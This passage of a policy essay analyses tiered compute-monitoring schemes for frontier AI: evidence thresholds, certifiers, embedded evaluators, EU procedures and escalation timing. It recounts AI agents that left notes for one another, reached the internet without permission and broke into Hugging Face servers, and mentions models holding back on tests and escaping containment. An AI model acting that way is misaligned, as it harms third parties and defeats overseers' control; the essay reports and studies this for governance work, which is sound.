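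A court would probably want more than this calculation before letting inspectors into a company, because after one positive result the model is still slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. The result also depends heavily on the starting assumption. If only 1% of the models tested are dangerous, the chance that a flagged model is dangerous falls to about 7%. This is another reason to use compute as a filter, since testing every small model will produce mostly false alarms.

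The 88% figure assumes that the two tests make mistakes for unrelated reasons, which is rarely true when both examine the same model. Both scores may be too high if the model's training data contained the answers, or too low if the model holds back when it recognises a test. Evaluators who run both tests may also overlook the same method of attack each time.

Suppose a second test flags 90% of the dangerous models that the first one caught and half of the safe models that the first one flagged by mistake. Both tests would then flag 72 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so a model flagged by both would have about a 62% chance of being dangerous instead of 88%. A certifier would usually learn more from a trial with people or a confirmed incident than from another benchmark of the same kind.

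### Why the way down needs its own threshold

A scheme could use one threshold for both raising and lowering monitoring, but the level would then keep changing whenever the evidence was close to that threshold. The next example compares a single-threshold rule with a two-threshold rule, using the same error rates and treating the tests as independent. The single-threshold rule applies the higher level of monitoring whenever the probability of danger is above 50%. The two-threshold rule moves to the higher level when the probability rises above 80% and returns to the lower level only when it falls below 5%.

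| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Test 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Result** | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| **Probability of danger** | 47% | 88% | 61% | 26% | 74% |
| **One threshold (50%)** | Lower level | Higher level | Higher level | Lower level | Higher level |
| **Two thresholds (80% and 5%)** | Lower level | Higher level | Higher level | Higher level | Higher level |

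With one threshold, cloud providers would start keeping extra records, stop, and start again within five tests, whereas with two they would change their procedures once. After the first two positive results, it would take four negative results in a row to bring the level back down. Thermostats use a similar gap between thresholds to keep the heating from switching on and off every minute.

Koessler and colleagues report that the UK nuclear industry also has two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. The risk is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. These thresholds classify risks and don't raise or lower oversight, but a monitoring scheme could similarly set two thresholds far apart and keep oversight at its current level between them.

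The drawback of this stability is that monitoring in the example continues when the probability of danger is 26%, which would not have been enough to start it. A company in this position could reasonably object, and under the Court of Justice's reasoning about general retention, the authorities would have to show that the threat persists. An agency could also keep the higher level in place by not running more tests. The specimen rule limits this problem because the higher level lapses after 12 months unless the certifier publishes new evidence.

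### When nobody can rule the danger out

Companies have sometimes acted before they knew whether a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it reached this conclusion because the model had clearly outperformed its predecessor on relevant tests and some outside testers said that it behaved differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic added that it might withdraw the safeguards if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

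OpenAI made a similar finding about Astra on 7 August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level, which a model can reach, for example, by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI therefore tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. After more tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the level.

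People disagree about whether a failure to prove safety should also trigger monitoring. The main argument in favour is that waiting for proof of danger can delay the response. Anthropic notes that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, so uncertainty tends to be greatest when a quick response matters most. If OpenAI had waited for a positive finding, it would have worked with Astra under the old controls for another 25 days. Developers also control access to their models and much of the evidence, so if doubt always works in their favour, they have little reason to look hard for dangerous capabilities.

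European law already accepts this reasoning for some other risks. Article 7 of the *General Food Law*, which Britain kept after leaving the EU, allows provisional measures when an assessment identifies a possible harm to health but scientific uncertainty remains. The measures must be proportionate, and they apply until more scientific information is available. In guidelines published in 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should continue as long as the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high to impose on society. It said the measures may also make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence.

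The argument against treating doubt as a trigger is that no finite set of tests can prove that a model lacks a capability. Every sufficiently advanced model would therefore meet the trigger, and monitoring would never end. The Court of Justice rejected general data retention for fighting serious crime partly because the risk of such crime is permanent.

Putting the burden of proof on those being monitored also makes less sense here than in food law. A manufacturer can test its own product, but a cloud customer cannot supply missing evidence about another company's model. EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, describes the principle as a way to protect the environment and human, animal and plant health through measures such as withdrawing a product from sale. Collecting information about companies is a different kind of restriction. Even in food safety, doubt alone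 isn't enough. *Precautionary principle*, a commentary on EU case law, describes a dispute over antibiotics used to promote growth in farm animals. The court did not require conclusive proof of harm, but it ruled out measures based on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk".

Anthropic and OpenAI had evidence beyond the lack of a safety proof, because their models had done unusually well on relevant tests. A rule could require similar evidence by counting "cannot rule out" as a trigger only if the model did well on the hardest practical tests and evaluators could name the further evidence that would settle the question. In the probability example, a single positive result, which implies a 47% chance of danger, might qualify, but a negative result would not, even though it leaves a 2.4% chance.

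A finding of this kind could justify level 2 for a short fixed period, during which the developer would have to give evaluators the access they needed to finish testing. Ninety days would have been ample for OpenAI's further tests of Astra but far too short for the trial by Hong and colleagues, which took almost eight months from the first session to publication. A legislature would have to accept a longer provisional period or decide without evidence from such trials.

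## Who should certify that a trigger has been met?

OpenAI itself decided in September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Few outsiders had reason to object, since the consequences fell mainly on OpenAI. If the same finding had forced every large cloud customer in a country to prove its identity, those customers would have wanted to know who made the finding, what evidence supported it, and where they could contest it.

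### Four tasks that need separating

Certification means deciding whether the evidence meets the trigger, and it is easy to confuse with the work around it. Evaluators first produce the evidence by testing a model or investigating an incident. After certification, somebody chooses the monitoring level, including whom it covers and for how long, and somebody reviews the decision if a company objects.

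The sample rule for software flaws mostly fixes the level in advance, because a threefold speed-up triggers level 2 and the rule permits nothing higher. But lawmakers can't foresee every case, so someone will have to decide at the time whether a particular developer needs level 4 inspectors.

If one monitoring agency performed all four tasks, its staff would run the tests, declare the trigger met, select the monitoring level and then hear the complaints. A mistake in the original test could go uncorrected at every stage, because nobody outside the agency would have seen the evidence, and correcting it would embarrass the people who had announced the danger. A higher level would probably give the agency more data and a larger budget, so it might also certify too early. The Court of Justice requires independent review of data retention orders to address the same problem.

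The developer is now usually responsible for all four tasks. In the twelve company policies that Stelling and colleagues scored, it is often unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it. Seven of the policies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to assign four responsibilities within the company: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. Dividing the work this way should help a company catch its own mistakes, but everyone involved still works for the company.

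Separating these tasks slows the process because each handover takes time, and an evaluator who ran a test knows its weaknesses better than a certifier who reads the report. An outside body could therefore reasonably both produce the evidence and certify it, provided that it doesn't run the monitoring. Review has to stay separate from the other tasks, because people rarely overturn their own decisions.

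### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with nearly the same access as employees. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to admit them, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the more extensive so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing the redacted material.

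Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, and evaluators with its level of access need approval to publish.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic regards details of its training and computing power as trade secrets. The specimen rule could expose such details because it covers anyone who uses a tenth of the compute used to train the tested model. If the certifier announced a limit of 10^25 FLOP, any competitor could multiply by ten to find the model's training compute. The law could avoid this by setting a few broad compute bands and having the certifier name only the band.

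OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes the terms:

- Apollo Research will place six people in the company for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.
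- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of whether models behave as intended.
- Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI declines to confirm something. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The four projects also leave a gap for compute monitoring, because they focus on whether models misbehave and whether safeguards work, while a trigger would usually depend on what a model can do, such as attack a hospital network.

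An evaluator's independence also depends on who funds it. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR raised $71 million in donations in six months and that METR says it takes no money from the companies it evaluates or their employees. METR still relies on those companies for access to their models, and some of its staff used to work for them. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

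Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest. Anthropic will pay the consulting firm directly for its evaluations, and the two already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

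Evaluators also rely on employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

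Good access doesn't make the tests conclusive, either. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific test settings. Embedded evaluators can give a certifier better evidence, but their contracts don't give their conclusions legal force.

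### The White House accord and state audits

On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord as voluntary. Each company promises internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

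Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Two companies could therefore hire different auditors, apply different tests to similar models and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the accord. On 4 October, Trump also announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that will coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by early February 2027.

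Illinois's SB 315 requires audits of large developers. An audit can establish whether a company follows its safety policy, but a model can acquire a dangerous capability even when the company fully complies. A certifier would therefore need to test the model separately.

Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. In its original form, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by auditors. Public registration would make it easier to exclude bad auditors. But if developers can choose among several private certifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one, and it could take longer for anyone to certify that a model has dangerous capabilities.

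### The EU's alert procedure

The closest existing equivalent to a public certifier is the EU's scientific panel of 60 experts, which the Commission appointed in June 2026. Members must not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and they must publish their interests.

The panel can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under *Article 90*, as published online by the European Commission, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. This standard suits an early warning, but it requires less evidence than a finding that a model has a particular capability.

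The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure:

1. More than half of the panel's members vote to send the alert, which means at least 31 of the 60.
2. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act or close the alert. If it asks for more information, the alert counts as incomplete until the information arrives, so the process can take longer.
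3. If the AI Office decides to act, it informs a board of national representatives. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer, evaluate the model or request changes.

An alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The developer then has the same extra duties as one whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold. But Article 90 provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers, so the Commission can close an alert that all 60 experts support.

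This procedure separates the tasks fairly well. The panel alerts the Commission, the Commission chooses the response, and the EU courts can review the Commission's decisions. However, the panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. The Commission appoints the panel's members and chair, and the AI Office helps run its secretariat. Before the panel can obtain a company's documents, a third of its members must authorise the request, and the AI Office must agree that the request is necessary and proportionate.

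Only three panel members, the rapporteur who leads the task and two contributors, may then read the documents. Thirty-one experts could vote on an alert even though 28 of them hadn't seen the main evidence. The restriction protects trade secrets, but it makes the majority vote a weaker safeguard than it appears.

The Commission doesn't appear to have received an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, about the meeting on 23 November 2026, reports that the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The questions concerned incidents in which models had broken out of containment.

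The AI Office is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop on the plan with experts from 19 organisations. Evaluators should be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. By that standard, Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would probably count against Accenture.

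None of these American or European arrangements appears to place a duty on anyone but the developer concerned. Action against one model might inconvenience the companies that use it, but it would not oblige a cloud provider to keep records or a rival developer to declare its training runs. A tiered scheme would need a new law to impose those duties once a trigger is certified as met.

### Choosing among the candidates

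The table compares six possible certifiers. Nobody has yet certified a trigger for compute monitoring, so the entries are judgements about how each certifier would probably behave.

| Certifier | Access to the model | Expertise | Independence | Speed | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer** | Complete | High | None | Days | Usually too late |
| **Private auditor or evaluator** | Whatever the contract allows | High, but few people have it | Depends on funding and who selects it | Weeks to months | Too late if it fears losing access or income |
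| **Government AI institute** | Good if the law guarantees it | High if it can recruit | Good towards companies, weaker towards ministers | Weeks | Too early if it also runs the monitoring |
| **Minister advised by intelligence services** | Little, but has secret sources | Better on threats than on models | Low | Hours or days | Too early after a scare, then too slow to relax |
| **Court or independent authority** | Whatever the parties submit | Better on procedure than on models | High | Weeks to months | Too late, because it wants firm proof |
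| **International body** | Whatever states permit | Potentially high | Good if no state controls it | Months | Too late, because states must agree |

Developers usually have a reason to certify late, but it can be weaker when the rules also affect their competitors. A company that has just finished training its best model might welcome rules that burden rivals still training theirs. A certifier should therefore treat a developer's declaration as evidence but still check it, giving more weight to an admission against the developer's interests than to a denial that protects its release date.

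Ministers can act within hours, but they face far more blame if an attack follows a decision to wait than if monitoring continues for no good reason. The long-running threat findings in France and Denmark suggest that exceptional measures can be hard to end. The NSA's role in the voluntary US testing arrangement raises a related problem, because an intelligence agency may want information about the models for its own purposes.

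Courts are better suited to reviewing a certification decision than to making it. Judges can check whether the certifier followed the published test and considered the objections, but they would struggle to run the test themselves. An international body would be most useful where countries want to rely on one another's findings, though it would first need access to the models.

A government institute seems the best main certifier if it has a legal right to test models and a separate agency keeps the monitoring records. Dario Amodei has proposed a similar division of roles for model releases. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wants qualified third parties to test models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw dangerous models, which he compares to aircraft inspection.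 His proposal would govern model releases, but outside testers and a public decision-maker would also suit a rule about compute.

### When the evidence is secret

An intelligence service may learn that a hostile group is using a model but be unable to reveal its source. Evaluators may find a method of attack that would help criminals if published. In both cases the certifier has good reason to keep the evidence secret, but then the companies placed under closer monitoring can't contest it.

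The certifier could publish which trigger the model met, the date of the finding and what kind of evidence was withheld. A judge and a lawyer with security clearance could examine the withheld evidence, with the lawyer arguing the companies' side. The agreements with METR and Apollo are a useful precedent because both evaluators can tell readers when redactions limit what they can judge.

A law could also limit what secret evidence can justify. For example, secret evidence might be enough to justify level 2 for 90 days, but for a longer period or a higher level, someone outside the government would need to have had a chance to challenge the evidence. Some real dangers may never produce evidence the public can see, so the cleared lawyer would have to count as an outsider for this purpose.

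### When the developer will not cooperate

A government can put considerable pressure on a developer that does business in its territory. The AI Office has enforced the AI Act's rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Employees and contractors can report violations anonymously through a secure inbox and answer follow-up questions there. A tip can show investigators where to look, but a certifier would need to confirm it.

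A government may be unable to fine or inspect a foreign developer, but evaluators can still test the developer's model through a public service, or download it if its weights are open. A successful attack in such a test is strong evidence of the capability. A failed attack is only weak evidence of safety, because the public version may refuse dangerous requests that the underlying model could carry out.

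Domestic companies would object if a foreign developer's model triggered closer monitoring of them. The objection is reasonable if only that developer can build or run such a model. It is much weaker for an open-weight model, since any domestic customer with enough compute could run it immediately.

The certifier may also have to estimate the foreign model's training compute. If the plausible range is 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the specimen rule's limit of one tenth could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. A customer would need about 1,000 chips to reach the low limit in 90 days, and about 10,000 to reach the high one. The low limit would cover many customers who could never build such a model, while the high one might miss some who could. The low limit seems acceptable for a few months at level 2, but the law should specify which to use before a case arises.

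### When certifiers disagree

METR's three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol could have caused a dispute. Fixing the scoring method in advance would prevent disputes like this, but certifiers may still disagree about whether the test was hard enough or whether an incident involved AI.

A law could give the decision to one certifier, require a majority of several, or use a quick-start rule, under which any one body can raise the level for a short time but a majority must agree to extend it. To compare these options, suppose there are three bodies with the error rates used earlier, so each identifies 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Suppose also that they make mistakes independently and need 10, 30 and 90 days to decide.

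| Rule | Dangerous models that raise the level | Safe models that raise the level | Time to act if all three find danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One certifier** | 80% | 10% | 10, 30 or 90 days, depending on the body |
| **Majority of three** | 90% | 2.8% | 30 days |
| **Quick start: first 90 days** | 99% | 27% | 10 days |
| **Quick start: after a majority extends it** | 90% | 2.8% | Already in force |

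The quick-start rule misses a dangerous model only if all three bodies miss it, which happens in 0.2³, or 0.8%, of cases. It wrongly raises the level unless all three clear a safe model, so its rate of false alarms is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

If the bodies examine ten safe models a year, these false alarms will cause about 2.7 unnecessary escalations on average. If each escalation lasts 90 days, the higher level could apply for up to 244 days of the year even though none of the models was dangerous. A 30-day period would cut that maximum to about 81 days and still give the second body in the example time to finish.

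The advantage of having several bodies also shrinks if they rely on the same evidence. If all three read the same test results from the developer and always made the same mistakes, every rule in the table would catch 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. The law should therefore require each body to use a different kind of evidence. For example, a government institute could run its own tests, an embedded evaluator could examine the developer's records, and a cybersecurity agency could investigate real attacks.

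The quick-start rule suits the move from level 1 to level 2, where acting early matters and a false alarm mostly creates paperwork. A minister could even hold one of the three votes, since a minister acting alone could start a brief escalation but not extend it. Level 3 should require a majority from the start, and level 4 should also require a court's approval for each developer.

The rule would also have to prevent a single body from raising the level again each time it lapsed. A body whose finding failed to win a majority should have to produce new evidence before it could escalate monitoring of the same model again. A body that hasn't voted by the deadline should count as opposed to the extension, so that monitoring cannot continue just because bodies failed to vote.

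## Can monitoring be stepped up in time?

A correct finding protects nobody if the next monitoring level starts after the harm. For a tiered scheme to help, three delays must add up to less than the warning time:

D + C + I < H

Detection time, D, starts on the first day a practical test could reveal the capability and ends when somebody has the result. Certification time, C, runs from that result to the certifier's finding. Installation time, I, runs from the finding to the day officials receive usable information. Warning time, H, starts on the same day as D and ends when serious harm occurs.

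Suppose evaluators test leading models every 60 days, so a new capability goes untested for 30 days on average. If certification takes another 30 days and installation takes 90, the total delay averages 150 days. The scheme could help against a danger that takes six months to turn into a serious attack, but not against one that takes four. Officials also need time to act on what they learn, so the real margin is smaller.

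Models would keep improving during the 150 days. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the length of cyber task leading models could complete on their own had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace it would roughly double over the 150 days, and officials would be responding to a weaker model than the best one available.

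### What makes each step slow

Tests can fall behind the models. In November 2025, AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months. It cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and two new models then exceeded both trends. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (word-sized pieces of text) because without the limit, the models succeed too often for it to calculate a result. Only six of its tasks take a human expert eight hours or more. Results can also go out of date within weeks. A newer version of one model did much better than the version AISI had tested shortly before.

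Some models never reach an outside tester. The model mainly responsible for the attack on Hugging Face in July, described below, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. Senator Warner's bill, which would give the NSA access to a model 21 days before release, would not have covered it.

Certification can be very fast if the developer does it. OpenAI evaluated Astra over a few days in early August and concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out the Critical level. A public certifier needs staff and a settled chain of command to work nearly that fast. The US government's testing centre, CAISSI, has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials said that the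 White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This could make companies doubt the centre's findings even when they arrive on time.

Installing monitoring starts with legal authority, which can take decades to secure, as a recent American rule shows. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to supply advanced chips to foreign data centres that rent more than a small cluster to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 760 H100s, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. The rule took effect after three days, and existing providers have 90 days to obtain licences. But the department had considered such a measure about twenty years earlier, in the mid-2000s, and dropped it because its lawyers found no authority for it, the policy researcher Ryan Fedasiuk recalls in Hindustan Times'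 *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*. ChinaTalk doubts that the department will enforce the new rule.

A scheme that needed a new law for every escalation would therefore almost certainly be late. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that a US bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, or 67 there and 290 in the House to override a veto. Legislators would have to approve all four levels in advance and leave only the finding for later.

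The technology for the yes-or-no version of level 3 is also far from routine use. In November Anthropic and its partners released FlashProve, a prototype that proves which model produced a reply. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof takes about 72 times as much computing as the reply. A provider that proved one reply in a thousand would need about 7% more computing, which might be bearable, but the proof gives no information about how the developer trained the model.

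Records from the developer are easier to get but less trustworthy. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each AI company to log all its chip-hours by purpose and let auditors check the log. They concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a million H100s could still hide 60,000 of them, enough for a run of 10^26 operations in 90 days.

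### Cyber capability from February to September 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough test of the timing condition, assuming a country already had level 1 and a law like the one sketched in earlier sections. Under that law, one certifying body can start level 2 provisionally for 90 days, and providers get 30 days' notice. Level 3 needs a majority of the three bodies, and level 4 also needs a court's approval.

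In February OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity, the level below Critical. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex system card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but could not rule it out. Irregular, a security company that tested the model, reports in *Model Evaluation* that the model did well on single tasks but completed none of the scenarios on a benchmark of longer attacks. A certifier should have left monitoring at level 1, because doubt about the model's capability would count as a trigger only if the model did well on the hardest practical tests.

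Better evidence came in April. AISI had built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it thinks would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended target.

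In May AISI reported that a newer version of the model had finished the attack in six of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in three. Two companies now had a model that could finish the attack, which would justify monitoring other large users of compute as well as the first developer.

In July, OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, though Astra had played no part in the breach.

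| 2026 | Evidence | What the illustrative scheme would have done |
|---|---|---|
| **February** | OpenAI cannot rule out "High" for GPT-5.3-Codex | Stay at level 1 |
| **April** | Mythos Preview finishes the simulated attack | Start level 2 provisionally, in force by 30 May |
| **May** | A second company's model finishes it | Extend level 2 by majority |
| **21 July** | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach | Certify by 20 August; level 4 for OpenAI in early September, level 3 for large developers from 19 September |
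| **1 September** | OpenAI names Astra Critical | Confirm level 3 |

Under these assumptions, level 2 would have been in force six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, while levels 3 and 4 would have taken effect about two months after the agents did so. The date for level 2 relies on hindsight. A certifier worried about the missing defenders might have waited for a real attack. In that case, even an immediate finding on 21 July would have put level 2 in force only on 20 August.

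The breach was also less serious than the harm such a scheme is meant to prevent, so nobody yet knows how long H is for a catastrophic cyberattack. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* mentions the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is some evidence that the warning time can be long, at least when developers restrict what their released models will do. The models in the July evaluation ran without those restrictions.

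### Sixty days of warning inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a detailed chronology. The first trace dates from 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents. On 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed such behaviour late that month. An alert followed on 27 June, according to Axios, but the staff on call decided the evaluation did not need to stop. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident after an internal service failed. It repaired the service and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. Three days after the repair, the agents were running code at Hugging Face.

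H was 60 days from the first trace to the breach. A 90-day installation period would have been too long even if a certifier had acted on the first note within an hour. The alert on 27 June came only 14 days before the breach.

But OpenAI had the evidence in May, so detection in the narrow sense did not fail. The people who handled the July incident did not know about the evidence or did not see what it meant. The company acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This account of May and June comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research also investigated, but OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

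Compute monitoring would have added very little. At level 1, officials would have known that OpenAI had large clusters. At level 2, they would have had records of a known company running large jobs. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had spent "a substantial amount of inference compute" on getting out, but gave no figure. Chip-hours also look the same whether an agent is solving its task or attacking someone else. At level 3, a check would have confirmed a truthful declaration that the job was a cybersecurity evaluation.

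Inspectors at level 4 might have helped if they had read and understood the agents' messages sooner than OpenAI's staff did. But they would have found those messages in OpenAI's internal logs, which an embedded evaluator could read without any monitoring of compute.

Usage records might have sped up the search for the culprit. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and was told they already had been. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a list of companies running large AI jobs could have saved four days at most.

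Compute records would have been more useful in August, when OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. Outsiders had to take its word for this. Job records from level 3 would have let officials check whether the chips had stopped or moved to other work. They would also have given better information to rival companies deciding whether to slow down too.

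### The case for close monitoring from the start

In July, OpenAI's agents did the damage during an evaluation meant to measure their capabilities. Stepping up monitoring after the test result could not have prevented it, however quickly the certifier acted. People who want close monitoring from the start expect more cases like this, with very little or no warning.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI development is on course for a catastrophe that could include human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, and want governments to build an "Off Switch": the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development whenever governments decide to. They think people who doubt the extinction risk should still want the ability to stop. The Off Switch includes monitoring because governments have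 to find dangerous activity before they can halt it.

Barnett and colleagues add that international tracking of AI chips should begin soon because delay will make it harder. They respond to privacy concerns by arguing that regulating a dangerous model once it is in use will require much more invasive measures and may be impossible. Monitoring a few large data centres now could therefore spare many more people from surveillance later.

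In *Taking control*, Miotti (2025) objects in principle to waiting for evidence. If-then policies treat a model as safe until auditors find otherwise, whereas most high-risk industries expect companies to demonstrate safety first. He also thinks it is impossible to wait until danger is imminent when the technology improves exponentially. His plan is stricter than any monitoring level, since it would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP outside a single international project.

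If extinction is a serious possibility within a few years, months of unnecessary monitoring are a small burden. People who think extinction is unlikely will judge the intrusion differently, and the July breach does not resolve that disagreement. It supports the claim that warning times can be short, but the important signals were in the agents' behaviour, and close monitoring of chips would have missed most of them.

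### Intrusion needs a reason that lasts

Supporters of a tiered scheme can accept that there may be little warning and still reject close monitoring from the start, because under the Court of Justice's reasoning, a general worry about AI would probably not justify it. If judges struck the scheme down after two years, the country would be back at level 1 just as the models became more capable.

A measure also needs political support for as long as it lasts. President Biden's reporting requirements ended when his successor took office. Companies and voters are more likely to tolerate monitoring that is based on a published finding, because they can see what it is for and what would end it.

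Close monitoring also produces alerts that somebody has to judge. OpenAI's staff knew their own systems and still misjudged the alert of 27 June. A government office watching every large developer would receive far more alerts and understand each one less well. Without a defined danger to look for, it would have no good way to decide which ones to investigate.

The political argument is weaker now than in 2025. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. But people who support safety rules may not support letting inspectors read what people type into a chatbot.

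### Equipment invites use

Civil-liberties critics worry less about the first use of surveillance equipment than about later ones. Once data exists, governments may seek new uses for it, as Denmark did when it tried to let police search telephone records kept for national security.

Equipment that can distinguish training a model from running one for customers could also be used for other purposes. A government could use it to learn which companies are working on a commercially valuable model, or extend it from training to people's conversations with a model. Barnett and colleagues list measures that go well beyond data centres, including tracking the location of key researchers, monitoring researchers' computers and possibly monitoring consumer hardware. They present these as options for a halt and acknowledge that they would significantly expand government authority. A critic can fairly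 reply that installing the first data centre monitors makes the other measures easier to adopt.

Barnett and Scher also acknowledge this danger. They compare four futures and rate the Off Switch as having a low risk of war, misuse and loss of control, but a medium risk of locking in harmful values or institutions, such as a stable authoritarian regime. They also rate the risk of lock-in as medium on today's lightly regulated path.

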